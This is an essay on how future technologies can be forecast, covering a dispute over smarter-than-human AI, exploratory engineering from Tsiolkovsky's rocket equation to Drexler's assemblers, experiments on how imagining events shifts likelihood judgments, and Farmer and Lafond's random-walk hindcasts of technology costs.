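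The University of Turku post distinguishes MacIntyre's point about concepts from another about justification. Suppose a theory implies a discovery that scientists have not yet made. According to the argument about justification, if they don't already believe in the discovery, they lack sufficient reason to believe the theory, and once they have made the discovery, it is too late to predict it.

Neptune is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can predict a discovery. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's mechanics, which already had plenty of other evidence behind it, to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the irregular orbit of Uranus. Johann Galle then found the planet close to that position. Counting the calculation itself as the discovery would again make the claim true only by definition.

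### Predicting what a machine will do, but not how

People can forecast a function, such as air travel, without specifying the mechanism. Mises Wire notes that some people predicted television early in the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set.

Forecasting what a technology will do can be much safer than forecasting how it will work. Suppose that engineers are working on three ways of storing electricity cheaply, and that each has a 30 percent chance of success. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. A forecaster can then expect cheap storage while expecting each method to fail. If one obstacle could defeat all three methods, the probability falls towards 30 percent. The forecaster therefore needs to know whether the methods share a weakness, but not which one will succeed.

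People can also predict that researchers will learn something without predicting what they will learn. The University of Turku post gives the example of expensive fusion experiments. Funders can't say whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but they can judge whether the experiments are good enough to find out. The post also suggests that futures research should mostly map scenarios rather than predict. That is less convincing for anyone who has to choose what to fund, because a map of scenarios doesn't show which of them are likely.

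### Häggström and Hattiangadi on smarter-than-human AI

A dispute in November 2026 concerned the same issue. In a video clip from the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi called the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless". She said the claim rests on recursive self-improvement, in which machines build machines smarter than themselves, but that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to do this. If people knew, she said, they would have done it already. She concluded that the idea is purely speculative and gives no rational basis for concern.

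Her colleague Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes these remarks and objects that the same argument applies to any new technology, not only AI. Nobody fully knows how to build a technology that doesn't exist yet, so by that reasoning nobody should worry about or plan for any new technology. Economists' growth forecasts would also be baseless, because they assume that technology will improve.

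Häggström uses nuclear energy as a historical example. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. Häggström argues that, by Hattiangadi's reasoning, Rutherford was justified and the warning had no rational basis, because nobody had yet built such a weapon.

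The letter to Roosevelt is a weaker example than it looks, because by then Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium, and other physicists had found that this releases the neutrons a chain reaction needs. Szilard and Einstein could therefore name a mechanism, though nobody could have written instructions for a bomb. Szilard's position in 1933 is closer to the one Hattiangadi criticises, because he had the idea of a chain reaction but knew of no element that would sustain one. He was right to take the idea seriously, but he could not have justified a prediction of when a chain reaction would be achieved.

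Häggström does refute the argument as she stated it, because being unable to specify how to build something doesn't show that it is unlikely. The premise is also doubtful for AI. Developers of neural networks write a training procedure and mostly do not know what operations the trained network will carry out. They have often built systems with abilities they could not have programmed by hand.

Hattiangadi is still right that someone who forecasts smarter-than-human AI by 2030 needs evidence for the date, and that describing self-improving machines doesn't provide it. Häggström neither supplies that evidence in his reply nor claims to, but he refers readers to technical studies of whether automated AI research could speed itself up. To call the forecast baseless, Hattiangadi would have to show what is wrong with such studies and with measured trends in AI. Neither of them discusses the record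 of earlier AI forecasts, which is also relevant.

Häggström also notes that her conclusion could mean that people should ignore the possibility however likely it is. He answers that people have usually learned from failed inventions because others survived and improved the design. But if the first failure with a superintelligent AI ended humanity, nobody would be left to learn from it. That is a good reason to think ahead even if the probability is fairly low, though it does not help us estimate the probability.

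### Exploratory engineering

Sometimes people can show that a device is physically possible long before they can build it. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler called the method exploratory engineering. It works roughly as follows:

1. State in numbers what the device has to do.
2. Use only well-tested physical laws, and materials whose properties are known or can be calculated.
3. Choose a design that is easy to analyse, even if better ones probably exist.
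4. Calculate how it would perform, with wide margins wherever the figures are uncertain, and look for whatever could make it fail, such as heat or errors.
5. If it still works, conclude that a device at least this good is physically possible.

This avoids Popper's difficulty, because every step uses present knowledge. It also partly meets van Inwagen's demand for detail, since the margins are meant to cover the details the engineer leaves open. The engineer doesn't have to show that anyone can make the parts yet.

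The standard success is spaceflight. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an analysis of how fast a rocket could go. When a rocket of mass *m* throws a small mass d*m* backwards at exhaust speed *v*ₑ, conservation of momentum means that its own speed rises by d*v* = *v*ₑ d*m*/*m*. Adding up these small gains until the fuel runs out gives

Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where Δ*v* is the total gain in speed, *m*₀ is the mass at launch and *m*₁ is the mass that remains at the end. The ratio of the two masses is therefore e^(Δ*v*/*v*ₑ).

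By modern figures, a rocket needs a Δ*v* of about 9.4 km/s to reach a low orbit. Most of this is the orbital speed itself, and the rest makes up for losses to gravity and air resistance. The fuel makes an enormous difference:

| Fuel | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Launch mass ÷ final mass |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | about 0.8 | about 127,000 |
| Kerosene and liquid oxygen | about 3.2 | about 19 |
| Liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen | about 4.4 | about 8.5 |

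*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an Epoch AI essay by JS Denain and Anson Ho, points out that Tsiolkovsky compared liquid fuels with gunpowder 41 years before a rocket first went into space. He concluded that the mass ratio of 19 required with liquid fuels was demanding but not absurd, while the 127,000 required with gunpowder was hopeless.

His result did not rule out every solid fuel. Chemists later made ones much better than gunpowder, and in 1970 Japan put a satellite into orbit with a rocket that burned only solid fuel. Exploratory engineering is better at showing that something is possible than at showing that it is impossible, because a negative result covers only the designs that someone has analysed.

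The equation also didn't show that anyone could build the rocket. A 100-tonne rocket that burns kerosene would have only 5.3 tonnes left when it reached orbit. If its tanks and engines weigh 8 percent as much as its fuel and oxygen, they come to 7.6 tonnes, so it can't reach orbit even without cargo. Dropping empty tanks on the way solves this problem. With two stages that each supply half the speed, the same rocket can carry about 2.8 tonnes of cargo. Tsiolkovsky published a study of such "rocket trains" in 1929.

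Nobody could have derived a date from the equation. A rocket first reached space in 1944 because the German army was paying for a missile. Clarke's work on communications satellites also shows that whether an invention is possible is a separate question from when it will be made. In 1945 he correctly explained that a satellite about 36,000 km above the equator would circle the Earth once a day and so stay above the same spot, and that three of them could relay signals almost everywhere. In a letter that year he guessed that such satellites were perhaps half a century away, but the first was in place after about 19 years.

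Denain and Ho admit that they chose these examples to make their point, and that the full record, including all the failures, might look much worse. One such failure is the physicist Gerard O'Neill's 1974 plan for giant rotating space colonies. His physics was respectable, but he suggested that the first colony, with room for 10,000 people, could be ready as early as 1988.

### Drexler's assemblers and Smalley's objections

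Drexler's best-known proposal, the molecular assembler, is a harder case. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described assemblers as machines that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place to bond. He worked out much of the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992).

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, raised two objections to molecular assemblers in *Scientific American* in 2001. He called the first "fat fingers". A chemical reaction involves many atoms near the one being moved, and he argued that an assembler would need several manipulators to control them all. Since the manipulators are also made of atoms, they would not fit into the space. He called the second objection "sticky fingers", because an atom might bond to a manipulator and fail to release.

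Drexler replied that assemblers would not need fingers of this kind. Living cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins from instructions without gripping each atom separately. In an exchange of letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley accepted the comparison but argued that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and so cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water and guide the molecules mechanically, more like a factory than a cell.

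Smalley's point about fingers was too sweeping, because a manipulator can sometimes place a molecule and release it. In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho at Cornell University had used the tip of a microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to a single iron atom. His point about water was better, because ribosomes show that molecular machines can make proteins in a cell but are much weaker evidence that dry machines could make diamond.

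Tsiolkovsky needed only one law and a few measured quantities, whereas an assembler has to carry out a very long series of reactions, in which small errors add up. If a product requires a billion placements and the machine makes one error per million, the product will contain about a thousand errors. For a 90 percent chance of no errors, the error rate can be no higher than about one in ten billion. Drexler calculated that very low error rates were achievable, but a calculation about untested reactions is much less reliable than one about the momentum of exhaust gas.

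In *A Matter of Size* (2006), the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the error rates, speed or range of reactions of molecular manufacturing systems, and called for experiments. That still seems right. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler in the forty years since Drexler's first book, but few laboratories have seriously tried, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that it can't be done.

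### What it would take to build a Dyson sphere

Denain and Ho want to extend exploratory engineering to help predict when technologies could be developed. They quote the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Denain and Ho argue that forecasters have thought hard about how capable such AIs might be, but hardly at all about how difficult each technology is to develop.

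Denain and Ho propose choosing one technology and defining it precisely, then stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control. Researchers would then estimate how long the work would take, and vary the assumptions to see which ones matter. Denain and Ho know of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

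One objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. A possible answer is that if a billion AIs with the ability of top human experts could build a technology in a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. This is the same kind of lower bound that exploratory engineers use, and it has the same limitation. It doesn't show whether cleverer AIs could build something that the expert-level ones could not.

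The essay's subtitle mentions a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors around a star that captures most of its light, but Denain and Ho do not estimate what building one would take. Roughly, a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance has an area of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. If each square metre of collector weighs a kilogram, the swarm needs about 85 percent of the mass of Mercury. Starting from one square kilometre of collectors, the builders would have to double the area 58 times, which would take 58 years at one doubling a year, or a little over two years at one every two weeks. Binder's figure of weeks is for solar equipment on Earth, and nobody knows how quickly a factory could copy itself while dismantling a planet.

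## Experiments on how imagining changes judgments of likelihood

Exploratory engineers calculate how a machine would perform, but most people with an opinion about a future technology have only pictured it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how picturing an event affects people's judgments of its likelihood. In a typical experiment, they randomly choose some participants to imagine an event, then ask all the participants how likely it is. Imagining gives people no new facts about the event, so if one group gives clearly higher answers, the imagining probably caused the difference.

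### Imagining an event

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought Carter more likely to win than did those who imagined a Ford victory. In another experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record, even though invitations depend heavily on the record. Imagining seems to have changed predictions only for the more vivid outcome.

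Earlier researchers thought that explaining an event made people more confident that it would happen, because they had linked it to causes. In both experiments, Carroll asked some students to explain the event as well as imagine it, but adding the explanation made no difference.

In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter ran similar experiments with 206 students. Those who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to think that event more likely to happen to them.

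The same researchers also ran one of the few experiments of this kind to involve a technology. Of 79 homeowners, some heard about the features of cable television, while others imagined using it. Rivadulla-Duró (2025), in *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination*, reports that when they had the chance to subscribe weeks later, 19.5 percent of those who had heard about the features did so, compared with 47.4 percent of those who had imagined using it. Those percentages fit 8 of 41 people and 18 of 38. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 48 percentage points.

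The cable study shows that imagining can affect what people do, but it is weak evidence that imagining leads them into error. Picturing an evening with more channels is a sensible way to find out whether one wants them. The homeowners were also deciding whether to buy a service that already worked, rather than judging whether it could be built.

Carroll explained his results by the availability heuristic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's proposal that people judge how likely an event is by how easily examples of it come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) tested the idea in *Availability*, a series of experiments with 877 participants. In one experiment, most people thought that letters such as K occur more often as the first letter of a word than as the third. These letters are in fact more common in third place, but it is easier to search for words by their first letter.

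The heuristic often works, because common things are usually easier to recall. *I did it before, so I can do it again(?)* describes a study by MacLeod and Campbell, who timed how long people took to remember an event of a certain kind and then asked how likely another was within six months. People who took longer gave lower estimates, which is reasonable if they were slow because such events had seldom happened to them. Imagining an event distorts judgments of its likelihood because it also makes the event easier to bring to mind, and people don't correct for that.

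### When the event is hard to imagine

If people judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it, then trying to imagine something hard to picture should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, tested this with 120 women at Arizona State University. The researchers invented a disease, Hyposcenia-B, and told the women it was spreading on campus.

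Half of the women read that the symptoms were low energy, muscle aches and frequent severe headaches, which are easy to imagine. The others read about a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. In each half, some women only read the description, while the rest also imagined having the disease for three weeks and wrote down what they would think and feel. All the women then rated how likely they were to catch the disease.

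Women who imagined the familiar symptoms rated their chance of catching the disease higher than women who had only read about them did, but women who tried to imagine the unfamiliar symptoms rated it lower than those who had only read the list. The women's ratings of how easy the disease was to imagine followed the same pattern.

The argument depends on the comparison with women who only read the descriptions. The second version of the disease might have seemed less likely simply because inflamed livers are less common than headaches. But the women who only read had the same information as those who tried to imagine the disease, and trying to imagine it moved the ratings in opposite directions for the two lists of symptoms. The study was small, averaging 30 women in each of the four groups.

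An unfamiliar technology may be hard to imagine, like the inflamed liver, rather than easy, like the headache. Someone in 1870 who tried to imagine talking to a friend in another city through a wire had no similar experience to draw on, and might have taken the difficulty as a sign that it would never happen. By the same reasoning, we would expect people to overestimate the likelihood of technologies they have seen in films. A household robot is much easier to imagine than a better catalyst for making fertilizer, but that isn't evidence that the robot will arrive first.

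This step from diseases to machines is an inference, because Sherman and colleagues asked the women about their own risk of illness, not about any technology. The inference fits Lam's point that a failure to imagine something may be due to the person imagining it. It also suggests that the failure can do harm even when nobody uses it as an argument, since the women rated their risk of a disease lower when they couldn't picture it, without reasoning that it must be rare.

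More recent evidence is mixed. Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, first surveyed 840 tourists in Bergen about events such as floods and extreme temperatures. Events the tourists found easier to imagine seemed more probable to them, with a correlation of 0.44. The survey can't show which caused which, since people may find an event easy to imagine because they already expect it.

Bø and Wolff then tested preregistered hypotheses in an experiment. Some participants imagined specific episodes in which they experienced flooding or extreme temperatures, while others thought about such events in general terms. The groups did not differ in how much risk they saw, whether the event was supposed to be easy or hard to imagine. Bø and Wolff had earlier found no effect for terrorist attacks either.

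These results should lower confidence in the effect, but they do not directly contradict Sherman and colleagues. Bø and Wolff asked about risk, which combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be, and their comparison group was thinking about the same events. Their "hard" event was also not very hard to imagine. On a seven-point scale of how easily they could imagine the personal consequences, the tourists had rated flooding 4.30 and extreme temperatures 4.66.

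### Imagining it again, or explaining it

People who work on a technology, or fear it, imagine it many times. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, studied such repetition with 30 students at Boston University. Each student listed people, places and objects from their own life, which the researchers combined at random. A student might have to imagine meeting a certain friend at a baseball stadium with a phone. The students imagined 90 such events, 30 pleasant, 30 unpleasant and 30 neutral, for 12.5 seconds each. The next day they imagined half the events four times and the other half once, and rated how plausible each was from 1 to 5.

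| Kind of event | Imagined once | Imagined four times |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The increase for neutral events was small enough to be due to chance. At first the students found emotional events less plausible than neutral ones, but repetition removed the difference. If the same is true for future technologies, repetition should affect people's expectations about technologies they hope for or fear more than their expectations about mundane ones, such as concrete. But half a point on a five-point scale is a modest change, and an event can seem more plausible and still seem unlikely.

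Szpunar and Schacter found that plausibility rose most in students for whom the events also became easier to imagine, more detailed and more arousing. That seems to support availability, but a companion experiment complicates the explanation. In *Coming to Grips With the Past* (2013), De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter had students imagine how events in their own past could have gone differently, and analysed the answers of 30 of them. Repetition again made the imagined events easier to imagine and more detailed, but less plausible. For alternatives better than what had happened, average plausibility fell from 2.89 to 2.59.

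De Brigard and colleagues suggest that the students compared the imagined event with the real one, and that each repetition made the differences clearer. An imagined future event has no real version to compare it with. But an engineer who imagines a new engine can still compare it with existing ones, so repetition might make the engineer more doubtful, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Derek Koehler reviewed the experiments on imagining and explaining in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He found that people who imagine or explain an event become more confident that it is real or will happen. He argued that to do the task, they temporarily assume that the event is real and see how well it accounts for what they know. While they do this, they frame the problem around the event, interpret evidence in its favour and stop looking for alternatives. Their added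 confidence remains after the task.

On Koehler's account, if a planner asks engineers to explain how a fusion plant came to be running in 2040, they will become more confident that one will be running then, even if the planner says the exercise is not a prediction. The engineers don't need to picture the plant. His account also explains why merely mentioning an outcome can affect people's estimates.

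*Inflation of Conditional Predictions* (Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork, 2006) describes an experiment in which 30 students in Israel saw pairs of Hebrew words and estimated what percentage of people, given the first word, would say the second as the first thing that came to mind. The average estimate was 49.6 percent, and the true average was 9.4 percent. For one set of pairs, the students guessed about 62 percent, and the true figure was about 4 percent. Once they had seen both words, the connection seemed obvious. Someone who reads "cheap solar power" next to "the end of the oil industry" may find the connection obvious for the same reason.

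### How detail makes a story more convincing

A description of the future usually becomes more convincing as its author adds detail, but each added detail is one more thing that could turn out to be false. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and since no probability exceeds 1, the two together can't be more likely than A alone. Judging the combination to be more likely is called the conjunction fallacy.

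Tversky and Kahneman tested forecasters for it in July 1982 at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul, and reported the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

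The forecasters also judged a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption less likely (0.22 percent) than the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36 percent). In both cases, the added event provides a cause for the other.

Each group saw only one version, so no forecaster contradicted themselves. The short version may have produced the worse estimate. Forecasters who saw it may have put the chance of a suspension too low because they had not thought of an invasion, while the longer version may have reminded the other group of a real way it could happen. Either way, at least one group was wrong, and a suspension with a stated cause seemed more probable than a suspension alone.

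A story quickly becomes less likely as steps are added to it. Suppose a scenario for a new technology has ten steps, from a laboratory result to a factory to widespread use, and each has a 90 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A reader who finds every step convincing will probably find the whole story convincing too, although it is more likely to be false than true.

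| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

People can misuse this arithmetic too. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2 percent. Trump won the nomination, though one result can't prove a probability wrong. But a candidate who survives three stages has shown strengths that make the fourth easier, so the later percentages should have been higher. The table also gives the chance of only one exact story. As with the three ways of storing electricity, an ending that several independent routes could lead to is more likely than any single route.

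The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political forecasts for two decades. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes his tests of whether imagining several futures would make such experts more careful. Experts considered what might happen to countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and worked through stories that led to each outcome. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and were usually the better forecasters. They were good at imagining how each future might come about, and this made each one seem likelier.

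For example, an expert might give three rival outcomes 60, 50 and 40 percent, which add up to 150. Dividing each by 1.5 gives 40, 33 and 27 percent, which add up to 100. But dividing them all by the same number doesn't correct the individual estimates if the expert inflated one much more than the others.

### When considering alternatives helps

Other experiments have had better results. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) started from the finding that people are wrong about 20 percent of the time when they say they are certain of an answer. Participants answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, and those who listed reasons for and against both before choosing were much better calibrated. In a simpler version, participants chose an answer and then wrote down a reason. Writing a reason against their choice improved calibration, but writing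 one in favour did not, apparently because people find supporting reasons without being asked.

Scenarios can have a similar benefit. In experiments by Paul Schoemaker, published in 1993, business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after they had worked on several scenarios. Most people's ranges are too narrow, so this is usually an improvement. Schoemaker's findings are compatible with Tetlock's, because someone who has imagined many futures may rightly become less sure of any single number and still give each story too high a probability.

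But considering alternatives does not always work, and it can even do harm. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork tried several ways of making their participants think of other words, and the estimates remained far too high. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked students to think of ways a nineteenth-century war could have ended differently. Those who had to think of ten became more convinced that the actual result had been inevitable than those who had to think of two. Ten alternatives were hard to find, and the students seem to have taken the difficulty as evidence that the result was inevitable, much as the women in the disease experiment did with their own difficulty. An inventor looking for flaws in a design might do better to write down two serious ones than to try for ten.

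Predictions of dates are particularly hard to correct. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 55. Even their estimates of how long it would take if everything went as badly as possible averaged only 49 days. In later experiments by Newby-Clark and colleagues, people who had described pessimistic scenarios for a task mostly ignored them when predicting their finishing times.

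Imagining may help most when people combine it with facts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people misjudged the risk of everyday activities. *Pairing Facts with Imagined Consequences Improves Pandemic-Related Risk Perception* (Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues, 2021) reports that people judged the risk better after they imagined an infection and its consequences and also learned the actual local risk. *Risks real and imagined* (2021) describes a similar exercise for older adults. Presumably the facts made people's judgments more accurate, and imagining an infection helped them take the facts seriously.

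### From students to engineers

Because these experiments assigned participants at random, they are good evidence that imagining can cause a change in judgment. But most of the participants were students judging elections, illnesses or their own lives, so the experiments are much weaker evidence of how much imagining would change an expert's judgment of a future technology.

One reason is that the researchers deliberately gave people little else to go on. Nobody had any experience of Hyposcenia-B, so the ease of imagining it could strongly influence their judgments. An engineer judging a new battery has measurements, and should depend less on how easily the battery comes to mind. Imagining a personal event can also make it more likely, because the person can help to bring it about, but imagining a reactor does not affect whether it would work. Rivadulla-Duró describes research in which people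 who imagined donating blood became more inclined to donate, so their higher expectations may have been partly correct.

The questions in these experiments also seldom had a right answer. An invented disease has no true probability, so the women who rated it more likely were no more wrong than the others. Sherman and colleagues showed that something irrelevant had influenced the ratings, but not that people who imagine things make worse forecasts.

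Expertise does not remove these problems. The forecasters in Istanbul and Tetlock's political experts were professionals answering questions in their own fields. An experiment that included experienced mechanics had a similar result. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, such as a flat battery or a fault in the fuel system, and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram put about 8 percent of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with several major causes removed. They should have put about 47 percent under "all other problems", but put only about 14 percent. The mechanics also failed to notice most of what was missing.

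This is probably the closest laboratory work comes to an inventor testing a machine in the mind. The mechanics knew about the missing causes, but the diagram did not remind them. Someone imagining an unbuilt machine has no complete diagram to check against, and some of its faults may be ones nobody has seen. Nobody appears to have run the obvious experiment, in which engineers would imagine some unbuilt devices and only read about others, and researchers would later check which ones worked.

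### Extrapolating by eye

People who continue a trend instead of imagining a machine make a different error, usually in the opposite direction, by guessing too low. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed participants a rising index of pollution and asked what it would be some years later. One such series is 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each yearly number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index will be about 22,000. Someone who just adds the latest increase, 93, five more times will get 613, less than 3 percent of the right answer.

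In some conditions, two-thirds of participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither graphs, an explanation of exponential growth, nor everyday experience with growing quantities solved the problem. Errors were larger when growth was faster.

The same mistake would distort a forecast about computing. The hypothetical chip that starts with 1,000 transistors and doubles every two years has 32,000 after ten years, having gained 16,000 in the last two. Someone who expects it to keep gaining 16,000 every two years will predict 112,000 transistors after twenty years. If the doubling continues, it will have 1,024,000, about nine times as many.

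Timmers and Wagenaar found in 1977 that people estimate exponential growth much better when it is shown as a decline, for example as land per person instead of people per square mile. If this holds for technology, a falling cost per transistor should mislead people less than a rising number of transistors. Plotting the numbers on a logarithmic scale, as engineers do, is more reliable because exponential growth then appears as a straight line that anyone can extend with a ruler.

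Later researchers have found the bias outside the laboratory. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that the more Americans underestimated compound interest, the more they borrowed and the less they saved. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans tended to think coronavirus cases grew by a constant number each day. Unlike Wagenaar and Sagaria, they reduced the error with instructions, and people who received the instructions became more supportive of social distancing.

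In all these cases the researchers knew how the quantity grew, or assumed that the growth would continue, but a forecaster does not know how a quantity will grow. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) argues that people's habit of expecting less growth than a trend implies may be sensible, because most trends in nature flatten. In its experiments, however, people predicted *more* growth than a series implied when it was rising slowly or already levelling off, as if they were adjusting towards the kind of trend they were used to. Someone who expects a steep curve to bend is therefore wrong about an artificial series designed to keep climbing, but may be right about a real technology, depending on how often real technologies have stayed on their curves.

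## How well extrapolated technology trends have held up

Researchers can test how often technologies stay on their trend curves with a hindcast, in which they forecast later years using only the records up to some past year, then compare the forecasts with what happened. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because a curve can pass close to every known point and still miss the next one.

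Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran hindcasts on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, polyester fibre and beer. They chose a simple model so that they could also predict how large each forecast's error was likely to be.

### The random-walk model

Let *y*ₜ be the natural logarithm of the cost of one unit in year *t*, so that a steady exponential fall becomes a straight line. The model is

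*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ.

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change in log cost, which is negative when the technology is getting cheaper. The last term, *n*ₜ, is that year's random shock, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *K*. This model is called a random walk with drift. After a bad year, the cost carries on from its new level, whereas most earlier studies had assumed it would return to the old trend line.

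Nobody knows the true drift, so the forecaster estimates it as the average change over the last *m* years. Writing μ̂ for the estimate, the forecast for τ years ahead is

*ŷ*ₜ₊τ = *y*ₜ + μ̂τ.

Converting this from a logarithm back into a cost gives the median, so the actual cost is equally likely to be higher or lower.

The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks add up, which contributes a variance of *K*²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly off, because shocks affected the past *m* years too. Its variance is *K*²/*m*, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies that by τ². The total variance of the error is therefore

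*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

Suppose a technology's cost has fallen by about 10 percent a year for 20 years, with yearly noise of about 15 percent. In logarithms, μ̂ = −0.10 and *K* = 0.15. Over the next 20 years the log cost should change by −0.10 × 20 = −2, so the median forecast is e⁻², or about 14 percent of today's cost. The variance is 0.15² × (20 + 20²/20) = 0.9, so the standard deviation is about 0.95. The 95 percent range, 1.96 standard deviations either way, runs from about 2 percent to 87 percent of today's cost.

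That is a very wide range for a trend that has lasted 20 years, and it is still too narrow. Real shocks tend to carry over from one year to the next, a pattern called autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by adding a fraction θ of the previous year's shock to each new one, and found that θ = 0.63 matched the errors in their hindcasts. This nearly doubles the variance. For the same hypothetical technology, the formulas give:

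| Years ahead | Median cost (today = 100%) | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 29% to 126% | 23% to 159% |
| 10 | 37% | 12% to 115% | 8% to 169% |
| 20 | 14% | 2% to 87% | 1% to 168% |

So the forecaster should expect the technology to become about seven times cheaper in 20 years, but can't rule out that it will cost more than it does now.

### What the hindcasts found

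Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only six years of costs, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the noise in that technology's own recent costs, so they could pool the errors for milk with those for transistors. The errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts. The predicted squared errors were too small by about a factor of two when the shocks were assumed to be independent, but both the size and the distribution of the errors fitted well when the shocks were allowed to be correlated, with θ = 0.63.

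Some of that fit comes from choosing θ to match the errors. But a single value of θ could easily have failed to match the errors at all 20 time horizons, so the result is still good evidence that the model describes how cost forecasts go wrong. More than 11 years ahead, however, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast.

The technologies improved at very different rates. Transistors became about 39 percent cheaper each year, and milk about 2 percent. Only transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing fell in cost by more than about 12 percent a year on average. The technologies that improved faster also did so less steadily, so a forecaster who expects rapid progress should usually give a wider range.

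### Coal, nuclear power and solar modules

Farmer and Lafond compare three sources of electricity to show how much trends can differ. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and after adjusting for inflation, coal cost about the same when they wrote as in 1890. Nuclear power and solar modules both came into use in the late 1950s. The cost of electricity from American nuclear plants then generally rose, by a factor of two or three. In 2013 dollars, the price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 ($256 at the time) to 82 cents in 2013, a factor of about 2,330.

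This comparison doesn't cover complete power systems. A solar plant also needs land, wiring and installation, whose costs have fallen more slowly, and it needs some way to supply power at night.

For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. The ranges in the table allow for larger individual errors, but random errors would have fallen on both sides of the actual cost, and these forecasts were repeatedly too low. Farmer and Lafond mention them as a reason to distrust expert opinion, which can suffer from vested interests and from experts copying one another. A forecaster who simply extended the trend of rising plant costs would at least not have assumed that the next plants would be cheap.

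Farmer and Lafond, however, chose the 53 technologies in the hindcasts from a set of 66, dropping 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and petrol. They judged improvement from each technology's whole record. A forecaster in 1960 would have had only the early part of nuclear power's record and could not have known to exclude it.

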